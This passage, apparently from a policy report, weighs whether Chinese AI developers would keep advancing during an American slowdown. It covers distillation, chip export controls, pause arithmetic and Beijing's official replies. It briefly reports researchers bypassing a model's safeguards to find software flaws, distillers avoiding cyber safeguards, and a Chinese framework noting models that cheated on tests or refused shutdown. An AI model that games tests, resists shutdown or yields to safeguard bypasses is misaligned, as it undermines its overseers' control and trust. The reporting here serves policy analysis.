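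Sometimes a follower learns only that something can be done. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1 and showed that it did better the longer it reasoned. OpenAI hid the reasoning and did not explain the training in detail. DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model 69 days later, on 20 November. It may have started before OpenAI's announcement, so the gap does not reliably measure how long imitation took. But every developer could learn from o1 which of many possible research directions was worth pursuing with its chips, and access controls could not have kept that secret.

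### The suspension of June 2026

If followers depend on access to the leader's newest model, losing that access should set them back. The US government briefly took Anthropic's strongest models off the market in June 2026, though for reasons unrelated to distillation.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls (Anthropic's *Redeploying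 Fable 5* (2026)).

The government acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. Anthropic then tested other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. In that respect, the government was withholding an ability that followers already had.

There is no clear sign that the suspension slowed any follower. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Fable had been on sale for only about 18 days, three in June and 15 in July. Developers spend months pre-training a model of K3's size, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages of training. This short window weakens the White House's claim that K3 copied Fable. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim either. It describes Moonshot collecting answers mainly from the older Opus models, and the only attempt to collect Fable's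 answers it describes was by Zhipu.

Opus stayed on sale throughout the suspension, and Chinese developers kept using it. Zhipu ran a ten-day campaign against Opus 4.8 in June. In a letter that month, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges with Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June (Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*), or about 640,000 a day. It later reported 151 million for May to July, at least 122 million of which were not in the June count. If those all came after 5 June, Alibaba's traffic rose to about 2.2 million exchanges a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Some of them may be earlier exchanges that Anthropic had not yet traced in June. Anthropic published only totals, which don't show how traffic during the 19-day suspension compared with the weeks on either side.

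The suspension was also a weak test, because followers had hardly begun to use the model and the suspension ended before its absence could have affected most of them.

### What followers lose when the leader delays

A follower can train on a model's answers only once it has access to them, so the leader can limit distillation most directly by delaying a release. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which it had sold to the general public, but MiniMax started using a new public model within a day of its release. Safeguards can also limit distillation of particular skills from a released model. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results.

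Zhipu then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, where it thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by 90% to 99%. The sources behind the Astra report said the defences had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI. So when one company withholds a model, followers lose only the difference between that model and the best one still on sale elsewhere. While Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, followers could still learn from GPT-5.5. They would lose far more if all the leading American companies delayed together.

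A delay in training takes time to affect followers. While Anthropic postpones pre-training, Chinese developers still have as good a model to distill from as before. The delay will deprive them of a better one only from the date in 2027 when the next model would otherwise have come out.

Suppose that 30% of a follower's progress depends on access to newer American models, and that Anthropic and the other American companies all delay by six weeks. If they train on schedule but release six weeks late, the follower loses about 1.8 weeks. The leaders lose sales but no research time, so their lead grows. If they start training six weeks late, their lead immediately shrinks by six weeks. The follower loses 1.8 weeks much later, which reduces the leaders' final loss to about 4.2 weeks. If 80% of the follower's progress depended on those models, the final loss would be only 1.2 weeks.

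No one knows the true percentage, and it probably varies among Chinese developers. It could fall during a long slowdown, as followers finish learning from the models already on sale and put more effort into their own research.

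## Would Chinese developers keep advancing if American ones stopped?

Chinese developers would almost certainly keep improving for some months after an American stop, because they could still learn from the last American models. It is less clear whether they could then go further on their own. A follower knows that a result is possible and roughly how the leader achieved it. It can also buy the same training tasks far more cheaply by waiting a few months, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. A developer at the frontier has to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones.

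Chinese developers have chips, researchers and ideas of their own, so some experts exaggerate their dependence on the United States by comparing them to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it (Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*). tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate these resources from what China gets from the United States, such as smuggled chips, distilled answers and American models that help with research. They argue that anyone planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap would become during it, rather than how large it is today.

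### Chips and the limits on buying them

The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cited by ChinaTalk. IFP calculates that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, but that distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted by the Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but he starts from a gap of three to six months. Both estimates are rough because there are few experiments to base them on.

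Other estimates of the American advantage in compute are similar. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's total compute if Washington tightened its controls.

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. It later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there, but Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese companies need official approval to buy the chip. He adds that remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in spring 2026 suggested that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

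The lack of sales does not mean that Chinese developers have enough chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese developers have got around the shortage partly by renting chips in other countries, which the US Commerce Department restricted in a rule issued on 16 November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips to any data centre in the world now need a licence if the centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

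V3's final training run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would have taken about 155 days on 750 such chips, and V3 is now two years old and much smaller than models such as Kimi K3. A cluster below the limit is therefore useful for experiments or serving customers, but hardly for training a frontier model.

The rule also covers access through intermediaries, and chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence,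 so the full effect will come later.

Much depends on enforcement of chip export controls. The Associated Press article *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Chinese chipmakers cannot yet fill the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power Huawei produces at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Huawei is producing less, since its share would also halve if its output stayed level while Nvidia's doubled. China also lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips, and cannot make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need. Graylin, who spent decades in the technology business in China, thinks export controls are speeding up the development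 of Chinese chips, and says that Chinese developers have already trained some models on them. But he puts those chips one or two generations behind. Faster development could matter over the next decade without changing what China could do during an American pause of a few months.

China's other advantages would not make up for the shortage of chips in that time. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is of little use to a developer without chips. She also cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. But China trains a very large share of the world's AI researchers, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that more of them are staying in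 China. A shortage of talent is therefore less likely to stop Chinese developers than a shortage of chips for testing their ideas.

### Methods that other developers copied

Chinese developers have invented methods that others now use, most of them designed to get more out of each chip. Three of DeepSeek's methods show how original this work has been.

**Compressed memory.** A language model uses a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier words in a text. It stores a set of numbers for each word, and in a long text these can fill a chip's memory. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, in which the model learns to compress these numbers and rebuild what it needs from the compressed version. Each layer of DeepSeek's V3 model stores 576 numbers per word (or part of a word), whereas the same design without compression would store 32,768. The gain over other developers'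 models was smaller because they already had ways of storing less. Moonshot used DeepSeek's method in Kimi K2, and the French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3.

**Learning from a group of answers.** In reinforcement learning, a developer needs to know whether an answer was better than expected. Developers usually trained a second model to predict the reward. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also from 2024, instead has the main model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the group.

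Suppose one answer out of four is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the developer has to choose questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle adopted it for its own open models in early 2025.

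**Sparse attention.** A model normally compares each new word with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. In V3.2, a small component quickly scores the earlier words, and the model attends fully only to the 2,048 that score highest, or 1.6% of a 128,000-word text. The overall saving is smaller than this suggests because the component still has to score every earlier word. Zhipu later used the method in GLM-5. According to Brookings, it helped V3.2 nearly match GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning with far less compute, though V3.2 was well behind Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's broader index.

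These methods show that Chinese developers can do more than copy, but each only made existing abilities cheaper. The largest recent change of direction, to reasoning models, came from OpenAI. According to ChinaTalk, Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that there is little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better software faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Comparisons are hard because DeepSeek publishes its methods while the American companies mostly keep theirs secret.

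Video generation is the best evidence that Chinese developers can lead. Graylin reports that in early 2026 Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 significantly outperformed OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo on independent benchmarks. Kuaishou and ByteDance run some of the world's largest video platforms, so they may have had better training data. Chinese developers have no similar advantage in programming or AI research, the skills that matter most in the debate over slowing down.

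### What China wants from AI

People who think China is racing for the most advanced AI cite the State Council's 2017 *New Generation AI Development Plan*, which set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Anthropic also cites the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has invested in AI and chips, and the Chinese military's plans for "intelligentized" forces.

Others point to the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence and focuses on bringing AI into industry. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government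 has also not gathered the country's chips in one place, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI.

Anthropic also cites the AI+ Initiative, as evidence that Beijing is competing to use AI widely as well as to build the best AI. The two aims are compatible, but they require the same chips. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, according to Graylin, and the chips that answer them cannot train a new model at the same time.

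Beijing's limits on the H200 are better evidence than the plans, because the government accepted slower progress for its AI developers in order to help its chipmakers. It would hardly have done so if it thought the next year or two would decide everything. But it might have done the same if it expected a long contest and wanted to win without depending on American suppliers.

If American developers paused, the aims of Chinese companies would matter at least as much as those of the Chinese government. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than their American rivals. According to Graylin, Chinese developers compete with one another to survive much more than they cooperate against the United States.

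The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a September blog post, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, that he expects AI to equal or surpass him at his speciality within a year. But he thinks that if he slowed down, other companies' models would end his career anyway. He also wants to keep Anthropic from controlling the most advanced AI. An American pause might ease his worry about Anthropic, but it would not reduce competition among Chinese companies.

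### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose that American developers lead by *L* months and stop completely for *T* months, while Chinese developers advance at a fraction *f* of their usual speed. The lead at the end is *L* − *f* × *T*. With a lead of six months:

| Length of the pause | Lead left if followers keep full speed | Lead left if followers go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (1.5 months) | 4.5 months | 5.25 months |
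| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | Followers 6 months ahead | None |

Chinese developers' speed would probably change during an American pause. IFP's figures imply that they are about 6.5 months behind with distillation and would be 13 months behind without it. If they kept full speed while they still had American models to distill, they would match the last of those models after about 6.5 months. They would then stall until their own research reached the same level, 13 months after the Americans stopped, and only then take the lead.

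This result depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is that China's compute supply keeps growing as before, which the November rule may prevent. The second is that distillation doesn't help a follower advance beyond its teacher's level. ChinaTalk notes, however, that Chinese developers can train on code written by an American model, check it by running tests, and continue with their own reinforcement learning. Programming is therefore where a follower is most likely to avoid a stall.

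The American lead at the start of a pause may be larger than comparisons of released models suggest, and ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate to account for this. With an eight-month lead, a three-month pause would leave American developers five months ahead even if Chinese developers kept advancing at full speed.

A pause also usually doesn't stop all of a company's work. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training will use only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. A company that postponed pre-training would therefore still use most of its chips for other work, including research. If the leader keeps a fraction *s* of its usual speed, its lead becomes *L* − (*f* − *s*) × *T*. For example, a leader that starts six months ahead and keeps 60% of its speed for three months still leads by 4.8 months if followers go at full speed. If they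 go at half speed, its lead grows to 6.3 months. The leader also keeps receiving the chips it has ordered, so it can train a larger model when the pause ends.

A pause sets the leading developer back further if AI is speeding up its research. Suppose that such AI doubles the leader's pace but does nothing for followers, who do not have it yet. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, a leader that starts six months ahead would be nine months ahead after three months if it kept going, but only three months ahead if it paused. The pause would set it back six months, rather than the three it would lose without the speedup. Followers would speed up too if they could use the leader's released models for their own research, as Anthropic says Alibaba has done, and they would keep that faster pace during the pause for as long as those models stayed on sale.

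The 12-month row of the table also assumes that a follower keeps advancing just as fast after it takes the lead. But it would then have to make advances without a leader to learn from, and the Americans could start learning from it. They have already done so on a small scale. Graylin notes that the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private, and a Chinese company in the lead would have more reason to do that.

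### How much delay does the lead allow?

Amodei rejects a full halt but thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and he wants to lengthen it too. He would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In its policy paper, Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. A three-month pause would use up half of a six-month lead but a quarter of a 12-month one. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue.

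Amodei's approach has no obvious stopping point. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, since no lead will ever feel long enough. The lead is supposed to give people time to reduce the danger, but some ways of getting ahead, such as using AI to build better AI, would increase that danger.

A very long American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that imagines how Beijing might react if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent, even if American companies saw their lead as time for safety.

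Others think the present lead already allows much more caution. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety measures its author has seen proposed would use up perhaps 1% to 2% of the American advantage. IFP's figures also suggest that such measures would cause little delay. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. A company that used 2% of its compute for safety would then lose about three days of its lead, and one that gave up half its compute would lose about three months.

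ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow its companies without an agreement with China and still keep its lead. It argues that limits on compute, or on using AI for AI research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer safety testing before each release would shrink it even less, because it also delays distillation. The newsletter essay *America First* makes a similar argument about open models in the rest of the world, but calls it speculation.

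The evidence for tests, audits and modest delays is much stronger than for a long halt. Losing a few days of lead would be tolerable even if IFP had overestimated the value of compute several times over. A year-long pause is safe only if Chinese developers stall when they catch up, and nobody has seen them try to go further alone. Astral Codex Ten notes that even Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a complete halt, mainly asks for a treaty that includes China.

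Opponents of any delay think a lead of a few months is too short to allow one. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The best argument for this view is that even a Chinese lead of a few months, at the wrong moment, could do harm that a later American recovery would not undo. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. Anthropic thinks a government could put such abilities to military use within weeks.

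This argument is strongest if the American lead is very short or about to disappear. If the lead were six months, a six-week stop would leave at least 4.5 months, and Chinese developers would still not be first to build a model like Mythos unless they overtook American developers without help. The argument also does not account for distillation, which gives Chinese developers part of every month that American developers gain by racing. And if every month were decisive, it would be hard to explain why Beijing has limited its developers' purchases of American chips.

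Some critics reject the idea of a race as a story that companies tell for advantage. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race among American companies when its chief executive called for a slower race. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself.

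The history is a good reason to distrust companies that mention China whenever a government proposes to regulate them, but they could still be right that Chinese developers would keep advancing if American ones stopped. If the critics are right that Beijing cares most about practical uses, Chinese companies would still have reason to improve their models to win customers, but Beijing would be less likely to spend scarce chips on going beyond the last American models. In that case a slowdown would be safer than Washington assumes, unless talk of a race persuades Chinese leaders to join one. Transformer warns that this could happen. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", had made it much harder to argue for safety in China.

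## How has the Chinese government responded to calls for a slowdown?

The Chinese government has neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. When the heads of American AI companies called for one in September 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman objected to the talk of threats and confrontation that came with it. On the same day, a Chinese standards body warned that AI might develop beyond human control. State newspapers were much harsher than the ministry, and some foreign reports treated the newspapers' commentaries as the government's official answer.

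### The Foreign Ministry's two replies

Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September. At the foreign ministry's regular briefing on Monday, a reporter told the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, that Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted companies to slow down, and that Amodei thought a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. The state news agency Xinhua published Guo's two-sentence reply in full (吴 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*). He said that all parties should promote AI that is open, inclusive and good for everyone, and that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

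Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) translated Guo's phrase "threat narratives" as "fear-mongering", and Western news agencies used the same word. "Fear-mongering" sounds like a dismissal of warnings about AI. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* kept "threat narratives", which could equally refer to talk of China as a threat, a subject the reporter had just raised. If Guo meant that, he was responding to what Amodei wrote about China and not to the proposed slowdown. He did not mention the pace of AI development or chips.

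On Tuesday Guo gave a longer and milder answer to questions about the American industry's warnings. He said AI was developing "at an incredible speed", so it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). He also said no country or company could find solutions alone, and that China wanted the United Nations to take the main role. His answer was much closer to Amodei's account of the danger, but he again did not say whether anyone should slow down.

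It is less clear what a third official statement was responding to. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (AP, 2026) connects the ministry's remarks to the advisory on distillation that American agencies had issued a few days before the essay. AP's account is more convincing, because the ministry was defending distillation as a common practice.

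### What the state newspapers wrote

The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, published its commentary on 13 September, before the ministry had spoken. Beijing Daily reposted it as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The commentary accepts that rapid AI development has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, which are problems for all humanity. But it calls Amodei's essay a "Cold War script" in which the United States first cuts China off from technology to widen the gap, then negotiates a joint slowdown on its own terms. It argues that a slowdown that excludes China would be meaningless because China is among the largest and most open suppliers of AI.

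China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, followed on 14 September with an editorial that called the proposal "self-serving" (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). According to the editorial, the American companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". But it also said China and the United States should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and described their planned talks on AI safety as an opportunity (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

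Two days later the Global Times asked Chinese trade and telecoms experts about the American debate. They thought that Amodei and the American officials who oppose a moratorium both wanted to stay ahead of China. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thought that each company wanted the others to slow while it continued (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). American opponents of a slowdown say much the same about China. Ma's claim was too sweeping, since OpenAI had already paused some of its work that summer and Anthropic later postponed a training run, but he was right that no company had slowed in response to a rival's slowdown.

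The party supervises both newspapers, so the commentaries show which arguments it is happy to see in print, but not what the government would agree to. China Daily also prints more conciliatory pieces. In May it ran *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), in which a Fudan University scholar argued that China and the United States share a duty to build guardrails. But in June it ran *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which attacked Washington for cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

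### The objection to chip limits

Chinese commentators object most to pairing a slowdown with restrictions on China. Amodei's essay asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, stop smuggling, and cut off Chinese access to rented computing power abroad. It also said that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei was asking for cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead, Stan reports.

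The description is fair, because Amodei does want both. He is relying on the American lead to provide time to be careful. He told CBS News that his proposal's "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). Under the chip controls, China would join a slowdown from second place with fewer chips to catch up later, and each side would have to start with the concession it least wants to make.

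The complaint predates the September essay. In May, Anthropic published its policy paper on keeping a lead over China. The state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the company should have been promoting dialogue but was instead advising Washington on how to slow China down.

Even without the chip limits, an equal slowdown would favor the United States. Suppose China is six months behind and developers in both countries drop to half their usual speed. Chinese developers would then need 12 months to reach the level American developers have already reached, so their lag would double. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would instead narrow the gap, so Beijing would have more reason to accept them than a common speed limit like Amodei's.

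There is no public record of any government offering Beijing a slowdown without chip limits. The 2023 pause letter came closest, since it did not mention export controls, but a non-profit wrote it and addressed it to laboratories. Anthropic's conditional commitment of June 2026, which would need laboratories in both the United States and China to take part, also left out chips, judging by Fudan University's account. Anthropic could promise to slow down, but it could not lift export controls, and it had asked for tighter ones a month earlier.

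The American government was not offering a slowdown in September either. Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's essay appeared, before Guo commented on it. Just before the essay came out, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted a general assumption that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks was impossible (Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Neither government has tested that assumption by making the other an offer.

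### What Beijing says about the same risks

A few hours after Guo's first reply, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). It has released a version every September, at the country's annual cybersecurity week. It could hardly have drafted this one in the two days after Amodei's essay, so the warnings in it are Chinese officials' own and not a reply to him.

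| Version | What it added | On loss of control and self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | A list of risks within AI systems and in their use | AI might in future gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Knock-on risks such as job losses; principles of trustworthy AI | Preventing loss of control becomes one of the guiding principles |
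| 3.0, September 2026 | Separate treatment of AI agents and robots | AI is showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement; some models have cheated on tests or refused to shut down |

In 2024 the committee described loss of control as a future possibility. By 2026 it was discussing real cases and said people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology "may exceed human anticipation and control", The Straits Times reports. Recursive self-improvement is also the main danger in Amodei's essays.

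The committee's remedies differ from his. For agents, it recommends a unique identity, the fewest permissions the task allows, human approval for dangerous operations, and removal of passwords and leftover processes when an agent is retired (OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*). Such controls would help with agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July. But they govern how companies run their systems, and the framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore.

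Version 3.0 also counts the loss of supplies through other countries' export controls as a safety risk of AI itself. Its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews. If an American negotiator proposes an agreement on "AI safety", the talks may therefore also cover chips. A writer for the newsletter Geopolitechs who has attended Track II talks reports that when Chinese participants discuss AI safety, they mostly raise chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Many of them also think that China already regulates AI quite thoroughly, while the United States has no basic federal AI law (Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*).

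### The security minister's article

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on 13 September. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists the six risks he describes: political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, a few countries monopolising technology, strain on laws and regulators, and a new kind of warfare. The six do not include loss of human control over AI.

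Chen's first concern is that hostile forces will use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) observes that he sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and rivalry with foreign powers. He does share Amodei's fear of AI cyberattacks, and cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the start of a new stage in which AI finds and exploits flaws on an industrial scale. The best hacking models are American, so an American slowdown would give China more time to repair its own networks, but the same fear is a reason for China to build an equivalent as fast as possible.

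Press accounts disagree about whether Chen was answering the calls for a slowdown. The Insider, a Russian news site summarising the Washington Post, says that he linked the proposal directly to American export controls. Bloomberg found no mention of the proposal in his article and no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. In the passage The Insider quotes, Chen complains about countries that restrict technology in the name of security. Beijing had made that complaint for years, so he probably was not answering the calls.

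Early in the article, Chen ranks innovation first, as "the primary driving force", and then security, as "the baseline requirement", in a translation by the former American diplomat David Cowhig (Cowhig (2026), in *2026*). He wants a platform for monitoring AI risks and faster progress on laws covering the research, development and use of AI (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). Laws on research and development could eventually cover the training of models, which no Chinese rule has done so far.

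### Governance abroad, from 2023 to the Shanghai speech

Chinese leaders have paired AI development with safety since well before the 2026 debate. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which they issued in October 2023, calls for equal emphasis on development and security. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and affirms every country's equal right to develop and use it. A slowdown that kept some countries permanently behind would be hard to reconcile with that right.

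At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects his remark with many others. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, looks for encouraging statements, so its collection is not a balanced sample. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to mobilise national resources for AI, rely on China's own technology and put practical uses first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

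China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan joined, but no major Western democracy did. In his speech there, Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (Hajdari 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). On the same day, Chinese ministries published an eight-part action plan. One part covers cooperation on safety, and others cover shared data, cheaper computing power, open-source software and training (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心 2026, *网信产业动态周报*).

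These promises were about spreading AI more widely. Xi spoke two months before Amodei's essay, but days after the Hugging Face attack began. A few days after he spoke, more than 1,100 employees of American AI companies asked Washington to help set a slower pace. Hajdari saw no sign at the time that Beijing wanted to do the same.

### What Chinese law restrains

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep illegal content out of its output, including anything that threatens state power or national unity. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration.

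Under a 2024 technical standard for testing services, a company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those the testers pick. Because a model that refused everything would pass that test, the model must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions, which it should answer.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Since 15 July 2026, separate rules have applied to services that imitate humans, such as AI companions. The regulator's draft of those rules would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have an employee take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide.

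None of these rules limits how large a model a company may train or how soon it may start. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer may therefore use an unregistered model to help build the next one, which is the step that Amodei wants to delay by 60 to 90 days. Hajdari reports that even for public services, the government does not review changes made after release, and that many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training.

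Other laws and plans encourage faster development. Since January 2026, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to supporting AI research, building computing infrastructure and monitoring the risks (金 (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*). At a conference in November 2025, a vice-minister of justice and other officials called for legal "red lines" to keep AI safe and controllable (China Daily (2025)). At the same conference, the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer said that China would keep prioritizing AI development until 2030 (Li (2025), in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

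### When China held back its own companies

The clearest case is the release of Ernie Bot, a chatbot made by the search company Baidu, in 2023. Baidu introduced it to invited users in March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after new rules had taken effect and regulators had approved it. Chinese companies thus waited months to offer the public chatbots like those American companies were already selling.

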